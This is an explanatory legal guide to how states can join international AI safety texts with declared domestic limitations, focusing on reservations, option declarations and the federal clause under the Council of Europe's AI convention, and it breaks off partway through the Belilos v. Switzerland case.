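# How states can adopt international AI safety standards with declared domestic limitations

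## What states are asked to adopt and why they attach limits

A declared limitation is a formal statement in which a state accepting an international standard specifies where, or how far, it will apply that standard. Governments have long attached such statements to human rights treaties, and they report departures from aviation standards in a similar way. The practice matters for AI safety because the rules now under discussion affect matters that states guard closely, such as military secrets, the powers of provinces and the freedom to regulate their own companies. A government that cannot declare a limit may have to choose between rejecting the standard and making a promise it expects to break.

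In September 2026, twenty-two political leaders called on companies to test frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, before deployment and to give qualified outside evaluators enough access to assess the risks (*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, published by the President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). A government might agree with all of this but have a defence ministry that runs classified models no outsider may see, a constitution that gives the provinces authority over some of the businesses evaluators would need to enter, and no public body able to test a frontier model. How much it has to declare about these limits, and in what form, depends first on the kind of text it is joining.

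### Treaties, technical standards and political declarations

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1980) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title. A document headed "declaration" can therefore be a treaty if the states meant it to create legal obligations. Each party must then do what it has agreed to do, and Article 27 of the Convention bars it from citing its own domestic law as an excuse for failing to. If our government ratified an unqualified duty to submit every frontier model to outside testing, it would be in breach as soon as the defence ministry used an untested model.

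A technical standard, usually written by expert committees, specifies in detail how to run a test, what to record and who signs off the result. The standards of ISO and IEC, the two large international standards bodies, are voluntary but gain legal force when a statute, contract or treaty refers to them. In civil aviation, the Chicago Convention of 1944 even obliges governments to notify the International Civil Aviation Organization when their national rules differ from its standards. Without a treaty behind it, an AI testing standard would apply to the classified models only if the defence ministry's own rules adopted it.

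States endorse a political declaration, such as the September Call, without intending to create legal obligations. The Hindustan Times pointed out in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) that the Call sets up no agency, fixes no technical thresholds and creates no mandatory testing regime. But parliaments, journalists and other governments can still hold leaders to what they endorsed, and negotiators often take the wording of later treaties from declarations that states have already accepted. So a government may want its limits on record even when it endorses a non-binding declaration.

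### Signature, ratification and domestic effect

A state takes on a treaty's full obligations when it consents to be bound, usually by ratification, though a treaty can provide that signature alone is enough. States that did not sign at the start typically join by accession, which has the same effect as ratification. Under the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed subject to ratification has only a lesser duty to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose (its essential aims) until it makes clear that it does not intend to join.

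The state submits its instrument of ratification and any declared limitations to the depositary, the body or official that keeps the treaty and circulates ratifications and declarations to the other states. The United Nations' entry for the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) lists the UN Secretary-General as depositary and 119 parties.

Years can pass between signing a treaty and ratifying it. The European Union signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights in September 2024. The European Parliament later consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, but the final decision remained with the Council of the EU, as Sud.ua reported in *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*. The EU ratified the convention in May 2026 at a ministerial session in Chișinău, according to CADE's *European Union ratifies Council of Europe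 AI convention*.

Ratifying a treaty binds a state towards other states, but its effect on companies and courts at home depends on the state's constitution. In the United Kingdom, ministers make treaties but only Parliament can change the law, so a treaty creates no enforceable rights or duties there until a statute does. The Dutch constitution lets some published treaty provisions bind people directly. In Canada, since a 1937 ruling of the Privy Council, then its highest court of appeal, the federal parliament cannot use a treaty as a ground for legislating on matters that belong to the provinces. Even in countries like the Netherlands, testing will often need a statute, because a treaty clause requiring states to arrange evaluations does not appoint an inspector or set a fine.

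An international obligation applies even if the state has not yet passed a statute to implement it. A careful government therefore looks for conflicts with domestic law before it ratifies, to find out which limits it needs. When North Macedonia signed the AI convention in May 2026, its justice minister, Igor Filkov, praised the room it leaves states to adapt measures to their own legal systems. The next steps were to be a pre-ratification analysis and the alignment of national law, according to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*.

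### The forms a limit can take

The *2011 Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties* (2011), reproduced by the Centre for International Law, classifies the statements that states attach to treaties. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, wrote these guidelines, which are not binding. In its commentary, the Commission describes them as a "toolbox" for negotiators and admits that some of the answers rest on firmer law than others.

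A reservation is a unilateral statement that a state makes when signing or joining a treaty, aiming to exclude or change the legal effect of some provisions for itself. Whether a statement is a reservation depends on the legal effect the state intends, and the statement's name is only evidence of that intent. Suppose a state said it would meet a testing duty through its own certification scheme, which it considered equivalent to the treaty's method. Under the Guide to Practice, that statement is a reservation even if it sounds cooperative.

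With an interpretative declaration, a state says how it understands a provision without aiming to change its legal effect. For instance, it might say that it takes "independent evaluator" to include a government laboratory with no ties to the developer. Sir Humphrey Waldock, who advised the states negotiating the Vienna Convention, observed that governments usually choose this form to avoid the law on reservations, as a later United Nations report records. States therefore have an obvious incentive to present a reservation as an interpretation.

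A conditional interpretative declaration makes the state's consent depend on its own reading of a provision. The Commission applies the rules on reservations to such declarations. A government that only explains which ministry will run the tests, without changing its duties to other states, has made neither a reservation nor an interpretative declaration.

Some limits are written into the treaty. In an option declaration, a state chooses between ways of complying that the treaty offers, and the Vienna Convention requires it to make clear which one it has chosen. Norway and Ukraine have made opposite choices under the Council of Europe's AI convention. A federal clause lets a federal state limit its obligations where power lies with its constituent states or provinces, but not where the national government can legislate and prefers not to.

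International organisations that issue technical rules have developed two further devices. A notified difference is a state's report that its national rules depart from an international technical standard. It is useful mainly because others then know what to expect. An opt-out is a state's right to refuse a new rule within a set time. A state that does not refuse by the deadline is treated as having accepted the rule. The World Health Organization's health regulations work this way.

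When a government votes on or endorses a political declaration, it can make a statement of position to explain, narrow or disown part of the text. The statement needs no legal form because the declaration is not legally binding.

The table compares the forms. In the strict sense, an objection is a formal statement opposing another state's reservation. States have only less formal ways to respond to most of the other forms.

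| Form | Legal force | Who may use it | When | Can other states object? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reservation | Excludes or changes obligations | Any state joining a treaty that allows it | At signature or on joining; a state that reserves at signature must usually confirm at ratification | Yes |
| Interpretative declaration | Leaves obligations as they are, but may influence later readings | Any state joining or party to the treaty | At any time, unless the treaty sets a limit | They may oppose the reading, or treat the statement as a reservation |
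| Conditional interpretative declaration | Makes consent depend on one reading | As for a reservation | As for a reservation | Yes |
| Option declaration | Fixes which of the treaty's alternatives applies | Any state joining a treaty that offers a choice | When the treaty prescribes, often at signature or ratification | Not to a choice within the options |
| Federal clause | Limits obligations in areas of provincial power | Federal states | When the treaty prescribes | Little ground to, since the treaty authorises the limit |
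| Notified difference | Depends on the treaty behind the standard | States taking part in the standards system | When a standard or a national rule changes | Usually not, though they may act on the information |
| Opt-out | Keeps a new rule from binding the state | Members of an organisation whose rules grant the right | Within a set time after adoption | Usually not |
| Statement of position | None; political weight only | Any state that votes or endorses | With the vote or endorsement | Not formally, but they may answer it |

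### Four kinds of reason

Constitutional reasons are the hardest to negotiate away, because the government lacks the power to remove the obstacle. The standard example is the division of powers with provinces, for which a federal clause is the natural solution. A constitutional right, such as the protection of business premises against warrantless searches, can also be an obstacle. A federal clause doesn't help in that case, so the state needs a narrow reservation or treaty wording that makes inspections subject to such rights. If the state lacks only an ordinary statute, there is no constitutional obstacle, and it is better to pass the statute before ratifying.

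Security is different because a precise declaration can reveal what it is meant to protect. A government that reserved the right to withhold a particular class of military models from evaluators would reveal that it had them. Negotiators tend to deal with this by limiting the text's scope for everybody, which the Guide to Practice lists among the alternatives to reservations. The Council of Europe's convention excludes national defence and does not require parties to apply it to activities protecting their national security. A political text can set a similar limit with a single adjective. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, states and companies agreed to release only the "non-sensitive" findings of their evaluations.

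A state without a testing body lacks the capacity to comply now and wants to tell the other states that it will comply later. A reservation suits this badly because it changes the obligation until it is withdrawn, and someone has to remember to withdraw it once the testing body opens. A treaty clause with a later starting date would fit better, as would a notified difference with a target date. The state might also rely on foreign evaluators. The September Call seeks access to expertise and trusted evaluation for countries in all regions, which would make this possible for a small state. The state would first have to check the treaty's wording, because if the text requires a national body, offering a foreign one as an equivalent amounts to a reservation.

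The remaining reasons for limits are policy reasons, when a state could comply in full but prefers not to. In February 2025 the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign a non-binding summit declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI that some 60 countries accepted. A British spokesperson cited the national interest and US Vice President JD Vance complained of excessive European regulation, according to eWeek's *US and UK Decline ‘Inclusive and Sustainable’ Paris AI Summit Declaration*. In November 2026, under a different prime minister, the United Kingdom signed the Paris Declaration, which has a different subject. Japan also signed, and its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, added that states could take different approaches to overseeing models, according to Libnanews's *International security of the AI* (2026). An option declaration or a statement of position suits such preferences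 because both leave the common text intact.

In practice the categories blur, and governments have a motive to blur them, because it is more comfortable to tell a negotiating partner that the constitution forbids a measure than to admit not wanting it. The Commission recommends that states give reasons for their reservations where possible. Reasons also help other governments judge how long a limit is likely to last, since funding can fix a lack of laboratories within a few years but a constitution may never be amended.

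### The AI texts open to states in December 2026

The Council of Europe's framework convention is the only binding international treaty that deals specifically with AI. Marc Rotenberg, who took part in the drafting, introduces and reprints it in *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (Rotenberg, 2025). In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and takes effect at least three months after that, so it cannot enter into force before February 2027. Political declarations have multiplied faster. The September Call was followed by the Paris Declaration of 9 November, which nine governments and nine companies signed, and then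 by the San Francisco Declaration, which Anews covered in *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). The body of technical standards, including ISO/IEC standards, is also growing.

Few of these texts concern safety in the narrow sense, meaning dangerous capabilities and loss of control over AI systems. The September Call and the Paris Declaration do, but neither is binding. The Paris signatories name cyber misuse, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, and loss of control as risks to evaluate. The Council of Europe convention will be binding, but its purpose is to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it calls for testing "where appropriate" and in relation to those values. The San Francisco text covers supply chains. The ISO/IEC standards deal largely with product quality and how organisations manage AI, and the Paris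 signatories still had to promise common technical standards for evaluating frontier models.

A binding treaty on frontier safety remains a proposal. On 12 November 2026 the European Parliament called for an international agreement, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, on technologies with global security implications, The Brussels Times reported in *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. Michael O'Flaherty, the Council of Europe's human rights commissioner, was also still urging states to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons ahead of a UN conference in mid-November, Digi24 reported in *Consiliul Europei cere „dezarmarea” inteligenței artificiale*. For now, the government with the classified models has no frontier-testing treaty to make a reservation to. The Council of Europe convention is the only AI treaty under which states have begun to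 file declared limitations with a depositary.

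## Matching domestic limits to a treaty's own clauses

A government whose law conflicts with a treaty should look for a solution in the treaty before it drafts a statement. Negotiators foresee many of these conflicts and write exclusions, choices and special clauses for them. A limit based on such a clause is safer than one in the government's own words, because the other parties accepted the clause when they joined and have little ground to object when a state uses it.

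### The gap analysis

Officials can organise this work as a gap analysis, which compares what the treaty requires with what domestic law and institutions can deliver.

1. List every obligation in the treaty, noting how strictly the text words it and whose conduct it covers.
2. For each obligation, find the domestic rule that conflicts with it, or the law, budget or institution that the country lacks.
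3. Look for a scope exclusion, a clause that takes the matter out of the treaty.
4. Look for an option that lets the state choose how to comply.
5. If the obstacle is the division of powers with provinces, look for a federal clause.
6. Read the reservation clause to see which reservations the treaty permits and when a state must make them.
7. If a conflict remains, change domestic law, postpone ratification or consider a statement of the government's own.

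Steps 3 to 7 run roughly from the solution with the fewest drawbacks for the state to the one with the most. An exclusion usually needs no filing, so the state discloses nothing. With an option, the state complies on terms that the negotiators wrote. A federal clause or a permitted reservation publicly limits the state's obligations, but the other parties agreed to that in advance. A statement in the government's own words is more open to dispute, because the other parties can question what it means or whether the treaty allows it.

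In step 2, officials should also record what it would take to remove each obstacle, so that the government doesn't declare a permanent limit for a problem that one statute would solve.

Suppose the government from the earlier example, with classified models, provinces and no testing body, wants to ratify the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024.

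### What the convention requires

Many of the convention's obligations require each party to "adopt or maintain" measures. According to the convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), a state may rely on laws it already has, and administrative measures, guidance and court rulings can also count. The report is the best guide to what the drafters meant, though it is not an authoritative interpretation.

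The obligations vary in strength. Article 26 is among the firmest. It requires each party to set up or designate at least one effective, independent mechanism to oversee compliance, with the powers, expertise and resources it needs. Article 16 obliges parties to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating the risks of AI systems. "Where appropriate", those measures must require testing before first use and after significant modification. Article 13 merely calls on parties to enable controlled environments for developing and testing AI. Under Article 16(4), a party must assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government that opposes bans needs no reservation to this clause, because it can make the assessment and decide that no ban is necessary.

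The words "where appropriate" in the testing duty give our government considerable room to decide which systems need tests, but it would struggle to defend never requiring any.

Its lack of a testing body is harder to deal with, because the convention has no transition period for states still building their institutions. If a state ratifies after the convention has entered into force, its obligations begin about three to four months after it deposits its ratification. The government can, however, assign oversight to an existing regulator. The drafters also accepted oversight within government bodies, provided that it is functionally independent. If no existing body has the expertise, the government should create one before it ratifies.

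The gap analysis may also show that a suspected conflict doesn't exist. Suppose the country's constitution protects business premises against warrantless searches. The convention requires oversight bodies to have the necessary powers, but it doesn't require warrantless inspections. The government can therefore write a warrant procedure into its implementing law and doesn't need a declaration.

### Exclusions for defence, national security and research

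Article 3(4) excludes national defence from the convention, in wording taken from the Council of Europe's founding statute. The defence ministry's classified models therefore need no declaration.

The national security exclusion in Article 3(2) is more limited. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, but those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect the party's democratic institutions and processes. The exclusion depends on the purpose of the activity, whoever carries it out. A private contractor that builds a tool for an intelligence agency can fall under the exclusion. If the immigration service uses the same tool for ordinary visa applications, the convention applies to that use. The convention also covers regular police work unless national security is at stake.

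The EU has described this exclusion more broadly than the treaty does. The recitals to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), which approved the convention on the EU's behalf, describe national security activities as "excluded from the scope" of the convention, whereas Article 3(2) only frees parties from having to apply the convention to them. The Council added that the European Commission should not discuss such activities or take any position on them when the parties meet. Other parties may therefore find it difficult to discuss with the EU where the exclusion ends.

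Article 3(3) excludes research and development on AI systems not yet available for use, unless testing or similar work could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A laboratory that tests an unfinished recruitment system on invented applicants would normally be outside the convention, but the convention would apply if the laboratory used the system to reject real applicants. Once a developer makes a system available, the system should in principle comply with the convention. The drafters intended this to include its design and development, so a developer can't leave compliance until release.

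### The choice about private actors

Article 3(1) divides the convention's coverage in two. Subparagraph (a) requires each party to apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. The drafters understood "public authority" to cover bodies from the supranational to the municipal level, as well as private persons who exercise official powers. A company that assesses benefit claims under a government contract falls under subparagraph (a), so the government cannot use the private-sector option for that work.

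Subparagraph (b) covers all other private activity, such as a bank's credit scoring or a company's public chatbot. Every party must address the risks and impacts of this activity in a way that conforms with the convention's object and purpose, and must declare how it intends to do so. It can either apply the principles and obligations of Chapters II to VI to private actors or take "other appropriate measures". Those chapters contain nearly all of the convention's substance, including human rights and democratic processes, principles such as transparency and non-discrimination, remedies for people whose rights AI systems violate, and rules on risk management and testing.

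A party that chooses other measures still has a binding obligation. The explanatory report states that addressing risks takes more than acknowledging them, but it also accepts that a party may need no new legislation and could use administrative or voluntary measures. A government could thus try to meet its obligation regarding frontier developers through voluntary testing agreements, as long as these address the risks. Article 3 also bars it from using the option to cut back its existing international obligations on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

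Each party must make the declaration when it signs or ratifies the convention. The convention has no default rule for a party that declares nothing. Such a party would have failed to meet its obligation, and the other parties would not know which of the two courses it had taken.

A party can amend its declaration at any time. The drafters expected parties that choose other measures to develop their approach as their regulation of the private sector evolves, but they set no deadline. The article also does not stop a party from switching from applying the chapters to taking other measures. The parties will discuss the effects of declarations at their periodic meetings, which may discourage a party from doing so suddenly.

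By late October 2026, Norway, Ukraine and the EU had made declarations, which the Dutch Treaty Database reproduces. Norway made its declaration when it signed in September 2024. In a single sentence, Norway undertakes to apply Chapters II to VI to the activities of private actors, without naming any law or adding a qualification.

Ukraine declared in May 2025, also on signing, that it would take other appropriate measures, and it repeated much of the article's own wording. Other governments can see from this which course Ukraine has chosen, but not which laws, agencies or voluntary schemes will deal with a Ukrainian company's AI system. The drafters wanted these declarations to provide legal certainty and transparency, and a state in Ukraine's position would serve both better by naming its main measures.

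When it ratified the convention in May 2026, the EU declared that it would apply the chapters to private actors that place AI systems on the EU market, make them available there or use them there. It will do so through its AI Act, the 2024 regulation that sets common AI rules across the EU, and other EU laws may contribute. Naming the Act lets other states look up exactly which rules the EU means, but it also ties a lasting obligation to a law that the EU can amend. If the Act fell short of the chapters on some point, the EU would need another law to fill the gap. It could not treat the Act as the upper limit of its obligation, because that would amount to a reservation, which the convention doesn't permit on this subject.

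The other 18 signatories had made no declaration on private actors by then, and they lost nothing by waiting. Waiting until ratification is sensible for a government that hasn't settled its AI policy, since the gap analysis may change its preference.

### Territories and provinces

Article 32 lets a state specify, at signature or ratification, which territories the convention will apply to. This helps a state whose overseas territories have their own legislatures, because it can leave them out at first and add them later by a declaration that takes effect after a little over three months. It can also withdraw a territory on similar notice.

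The explanatory report states that excluding part of a country without a valid reason would be incompatible with the convention's object and purpose. It gives a different legal status or legal system as examples of valid reasons. A government could not exclude the province where its largest AI developer is headquartered solely to exempt the company from the rules.

Ukraine has declared that the convention will not apply to its Russian-occupied territory until the aggression ends and Ukraine regains control of its borders and restores constitutional order there. A state has an evident reason to exclude territory where it cannot enforce its laws, though the drafters did not list this reason. The EU's territorial declaration refers to the areas where the EU treaties apply and covers only matters within the EU's competence.

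For the provinces in our example, the relevant provision is the federal clause in Article 33. It lets a federal state assume obligations in line with the fundamental principles governing relations between its central government and its constituent states. The state must invoke the clause by written notification when it signs or ratifies. According to the Council of Europe's report, the clause exists because some federal governments lack the constitutional power to fulfil all of a treaty's obligations, and the drafters wanted as many states as possible to join. Older treaties, including the 1951 refugee convention and the 1972 World Heritage Convention, contain similar clauses.

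Under the federal clause, the convention must still apply to the central government, including its ministries. Any variation in coverage must be based on the constitution or on other fundamental principles and practices concerning the division of powers. Where the provinces have jurisdiction and no constitutional duty to legislate, the federal government must send them the relevant provisions with a favourable opinion and encourage them to act. If our government's parliament could regulate frontier developers under its power over national trade, the clause would not excuse it from doing so. But if only the provinces could regulate hospitals, the clause would apply to a hospital's diagnostic system.

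A federal state can combine this clause with either choice on private actors. Canada, for example, could apply Chapters II to VI to companies and still reserve its position on matters that belong to the provinces. Canada, Switzerland and the United States, all federations, signed without invoking the clause. They can still invoke it when they ratify, but not later. If a state omits the notification at ratification, its federal government may be answerable for laws that only its provinces can pass.

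### The ban on other reservations

Article 34 permits only the federal reservation. A state cannot reserve against the testing provisions, the rules on remedies or the duty to have an oversight body, however narrowly it words the exception. Step 6 of the gap analysis is therefore short for this convention.

A government can still make an interpretative declaration because Article 34 bans only reservations, but it can't avoid that ban by calling an exception an interpretation.

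For our government and some comparable cases, the completed analysis might look like this.

| Domestic limit | Clause | What the government does |
|---|---|---|
| Classified models at the defence ministry | Article 3(4) | Files nothing |
| An intelligence agency uses a commercial model | Article 3(2) | Files nothing, but keeps the use within international law |
| A university develops an experimental system | Article 3(3) | Files nothing, and checks again before release or before tests that could affect people's rights |
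| The government prefers voluntary rules for companies | Article 3(1)(b) | Declares "other appropriate measures" and, ideally, names them |
| An overseas territory has its own legal system | Article 32 | Specifies the territories to which the convention applies |
| Only the provinces can regulate part of the field | Articles 33 and 34(1) | Makes the federal reservation and recommends the provisions to the provinces |
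| No public body can oversee AI systems | None | Creates or designates one before ratifying |
| The constitution forbids searches without a warrant | None needed | Writes a warrant procedure into the implementing law |

If no clause covers an obstacle and parliament will not remove it, the state should stay out for now. Joining the convention with the intention of leaving under Article 35, which takes a little over three months' notice, would be a poor way to deal with a conflict the state already knew about.

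### Ratifications by December 2026

The convention has not yet entered into force. Bosnia and Herzegovina became the second to ratify, after the EU, on 28 October 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). It had not made a declaration on private actors when it signed, so one was due when it ratified. The Council of Europe's entries for November list no further ratifications.

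Three more signatories must ratify, including at least two member states of the Council of Europe. The EU does not count as a member state. If the fifth ratification came before the end of December, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

The EU's 27 countries all belong to the Council of Europe but are unlikely to help reach that number. The Council of the European Union decided that the EU has exclusive competence to conclude the convention and that only the EU should therefore become a party. The missing ratifications by Council of Europe members will probably have to come from the 14 other members that have signed but not ratified, such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

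This arrangement may change after the convention enters into force. The EU wants 27 votes at the meetings of the parties, one for each member state. If it cannot get them, the Commission should propose that the member states join alongside the EU. Each would then have to make its own declaration on private actors, presumably in terms close to the EU's.

### Does the private-sector option leave a gap?

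The Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly, campaign groups and the legal scholar Vladislava Stoyanova have criticised the private-sector option for leaving a gap in the convention. The text supports their criticism. According to the explanatory report, the drafters wanted to help states apply existing human rights to AI through the specific obligations in Chapters II to VI, not to create new rights. A state that takes other measures can leave out those obligations for most of the private sector. It must still respect existing human rights law, but that law applied to it before it joined, so the convention may add little in this area.

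A company might, for example, use an AI system to reject tenants. A state that applies the chapters must ensure that people whose rights the system may significantly affect can get enough information to contest its decisions and can complain to an authority. A state that takes other measures might rely on a voluntary code for landlords. It would be debatable whether the code was adequate, because the convention does not list minimum measures for that case.

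Defenders of the option reply that wide participation required it. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe took part in the negotiations, including the United States, Japan and Canada, and their approaches to regulating companies differ. The reply is plausible, but the drafters cited wide participation only as a reason for the federal clause, and justified the convention's general flexibility by the diversity of the parties' legal systems.

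The option has so far attracted signatures from five of the eleven outside states (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay), but none of the five has ratified or declared which course it will take. Two of the three declarations on record apply the chapters to private actors, so the gap could be smaller than the critics fear. The gap would matter most if the United States, home to several of the leading AI developers, ratified and relied on voluntary measures.

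A stricter treaty might have made this choice temporary, for instance by requiring states that take other measures to review their declaration every five years and explain why they were not yet ready to apply the chapters. The present text requires parties to report periodically on what they have done, but not to justify keeping the looser option.

### Frontier risks outside the convention

Even if a state applied every chapter to its companies, its treaty obligations would not cover much of frontier safety. The convention covers AI activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A biological attack or a loss of control over an AI system would threaten people's lives, so a government could reasonably include tests for these dangers in its Article 16 measures. But the convention doesn't name these dangers or specify any test for them, and other parties would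 find it hard to insist on one.

The research exclusion matters more for frontier models than for most AI systems, because some of the dangers arise before release. A developer might find during training that a model can plan cyberattacks, or somemight steal the model before it is released. As long as the developer's work counts as research and does not itself threaten anyone's rights, the convention places no safety duty on the state for that work. It is less clear whether the exclusion applies when a company keeps a model from the public but lets its staff use it for daily work, because the convention does not define "made available for use". A government that wants to cover internal use should say so in its own legislation.

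Some cooperation remains possible at this stage because the research exclusion leaves Article 25(2) intact. Under that article, parties exchange information, as appropriate, on significant risks, including those that have arisen in research. A government that learned of an alarming result in an unreleased model would have a basis in the treaty for warning the other parties, but the article doesn't oblige it to make developers report such results.

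The convention also excludes defence entirely, so it gives other states no way to ask whether an army tests its models for loss of control. A commercial model that an intelligence agency adapts for its own operations can also fall outside the convention, even though the version on public sale is still covered.

China, another leading developer of AI, did not take part in the negotiations and has not signed. It could join only after the convention enters into force, and only if the parties unanimously agree to invite it.

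Article 22 allows any party to give wider protection than the convention requires, so a state can regulate frontier research at home without waiting for the others. The parties would need a new agreement to bind other states as well. The preamble refers to possible further instruments on specific issues, and a protocol on frontier models could cover the research that Article 3(3) excludes. Its negotiators would have to decide which limits to write into the text and whether to permit reservations.

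## Drafting a reservation or interpretative declaration

Many treaties have no rule on reservations, and a future treaty on frontier models might not have one either. If such a treaty has no suitable clause, a government can write its own limit. The general law of treaties then determines whether that limit has any effect.

The basic rules are in the Vienna Convention, where Article 2(1)(d) defines a reservation, Article 19 sets out when a state may make one, and Article 23 covers procedure. The Guide to Practice, printed in the International Law Commission's *Reservations to Treaties*, fills in much of the detail.

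Some of the Guide's rules are binding, although the Guide itself is not. In a draft introduction to the Guide, the International Law Commission (2011) counted the ban on reservations that defeat a treaty's object and purpose among the rules that apply to every state, including those outside the Vienna Convention. The ban therefore applies to the United States, which has never ratified the Convention. The guideline on reviewing reservations periodically is only a recommendation.

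### Effect and label

The definition of a reservation in Article 2(1)(d) covers statements "however phrased or named", so whether a statement is a reservation depends on its intended effect, not its label. The Guide adds that a reservation can concern the treaty as a whole in some specific respect. For example, a state would be making a reservation if it accepted every article of an AI treaty but exempted its navy from all of them.

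An interpretative declaration does not change the state's obligations, but a court that later interprets the treaty may consider the declaration and whether other states approved or opposed it.

Drafters who are unsure whether they have written an interpretative declaration, a conditional interpretative declaration or a reservation can ask what their government would do if a court rejected its reading of the text. If the government would follow the court's reading, the statement is an interpretative declaration. If the government would reply that it had never consented to any other reading, the declaration is conditional, and the rules on reservations apply. If the statement removes part of the obligation without relying on any reading of the text, it is a reservation.

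When a treaty bans reservations, the Guide presumes that a statement about the treaty's provisions is not a reservation unless it is meant to exclude or change their effect.

Official records can label option declarations as reservations. The Council of Europe's AI convention gives parties two options for private actors, and the EU declared that it accepted the fuller one. The Dutch Treaty Database files this declaration as an "added reservation", and it lists Ukraine's choice of other measures under the same heading. Both are option declarations, which the Guide places outside the law on reservations. Counting reservations by the database's headings would therefore produce several, although the convention bans nearly all reservations.

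### The three tests

Article 19 lets a state make a reservation when it signs or joins a treaty, subject to three tests. Drafters can usually settle the first two by reading the treaty, but the third takes judgement, so it makes sense to take them in order.

Drafters first need to check whether the treaty forbids the reservation. A treaty can forbid all reservations, reservations to particular provisions, or a category of reservations. The European Convention on Human Rights, for example, forbids reservations "of a general character". If a prohibition covers what the government wants to do, rewording the reservation will not make it permissible.

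The second question is whether the treaty allows only specified reservations, and this one is not among them. The Council of Europe's AI convention works this way, allowing only a federal reservation. A United Nations (2005) report on human rights treaties describes another case, the protocol to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights that abolishes the death penalty. A state may reserve the right to use the penalty in wartime for the most serious military crimes, but only if it does so on joining. It must also send the UN Secretary-General the relevant national law and give notice when a state of war begins or ends. Negotiators of a frontier AI treaty could write a similar exception for defence.

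A reservation that passes these two tests may still have to be compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. This requirement applies if the treaty forbids some reservations but does not mention this one, or if it permits reservations to, say, its testing article without defining what they may contain.

The third test is whether the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Under the Guide, a reservation is incompatible if it affects an essential element of the treaty in a way that impairs its reason for existing. To find the object and purpose, one reads the treaty's terms in context, especially the title and preamble. The negotiating history and the parties' later practice can also help.

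If a treaty is meant to stop developers from releasing dangerous models, a state could probably reserve against a rule on the format of test reports, but hardly against testing itself. Reservations to monitoring provisions are harder to judge. The Guide accepts them in principle, but not where they undermine a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. A state would therefore have little room to reserve against inspections in an AI treaty whose main achievement was an international inspection system.

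Lawyers can reasonably disagree about a treaty's object and purpose, particularly when its preamble lists several aims. Other parties, courts and treaty monitoring bodies can assess a reservation within their own powers, so a government should expect to defend its view more than once.

### Form and timing

Under Article 23, a reservation must be in writing, and the state must communicate it to the other parties and to states entitled to join. It normally does this through the depositary, which also checks the form. If a government sends a reservation by email, it must follow up with a diplomatic note, but the reservation still counts as made on the date of the email.

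A head of state, head of government or foreign minister can make a reservation by virtue of their office. A minister for digital affairs would ordinarily need full powers, a document authorising the minister to act for the state. Each state's own law sets the domestic approval procedure, but a government that skipped a required parliamentary vote could not later cite the omission to have its reservation declared invalid.

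If a state makes a reservation when signing a treaty that is subject to ratification, it must formally confirm the reservation in writing when it ratifies. The reservation then counts as made on the date of confirmation. The state does not need to confirm the reservation if signature alone binds it, or if the treaty expressly allows reservations at signature. The officials who wrote the reservation may have moved on by the time of ratification, so the file should contain a reminder to confirm it.

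A state usually cannot add a reservation after it ratifies a treaty. The Guide permits a late reservation only if the treaty allows it or no other party opposes it. The other parties normally have twelve months to oppose the reservation, and any one of them can block it.

The same rule applies to widening a reservation. A state that had exempted its armed forces' models could not later exempt its intelligence service's models by interpreting the original reservation broadly. It would need a new version, and if any party objected, the original would stand. A state can, however, withdraw all or part of a reservation without anyone's consent. Starting with a broader reservation than the state needs could avoid having to widen it later, but would also make it more likely to fail the object-and-purpose test.

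Interpretative declarations are much less formal than reservations. A state can make one at any time unless the treaty sets a limit, and need not confirm it at ratification. The declaration should preferably be in writing. The state can change it later, though the change may have less effect where other parties have relied on the first version.

### *Belilos v. Switzerland*

The best-known case on mislabelled statements arose from a small fine. According to legalanthology.ch's *Belilos v Switzerland (Application No. 10328/83)*, about 60 or 70 people marched through Lausanne without a permit in April 1981 to demand a youth centre. Police reported Marlène Belilos, a student, for taking part, and the city's Police Board fined her 200 Swiss francs in her absence. She denied having been there, and her former husband testified that he had been with her in a café. The Board believed the police but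 reduced the fine to 120 francs.

Belilos wanted a court to hear the evidence again. The cantonal court could check the Board's procedure and how it applied the law, but it had limited power to review the facts and could not hear witnesses. She argued that this breached Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a fair hearing before an independent tribunal.

Switzerland had attached an "interpretative declaration" to Article 6 when it ratified the Convention in 1974. It declared that the guarantee was "intended solely to ensure ultimate control by the judiciary" over the decisions of public authorities. The Swiss courts relied on this declaration in rejecting her appeals.

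The Swiss government argued at the European Court of Human Rights that its declaration amounted to a reservation, because a mere interpretation would not have put the case outside the Convention's scope. Belilos replied that Switzerland had made two reservations and two interpretative declarations in the same instrument and must have chosen the terms deliberately.

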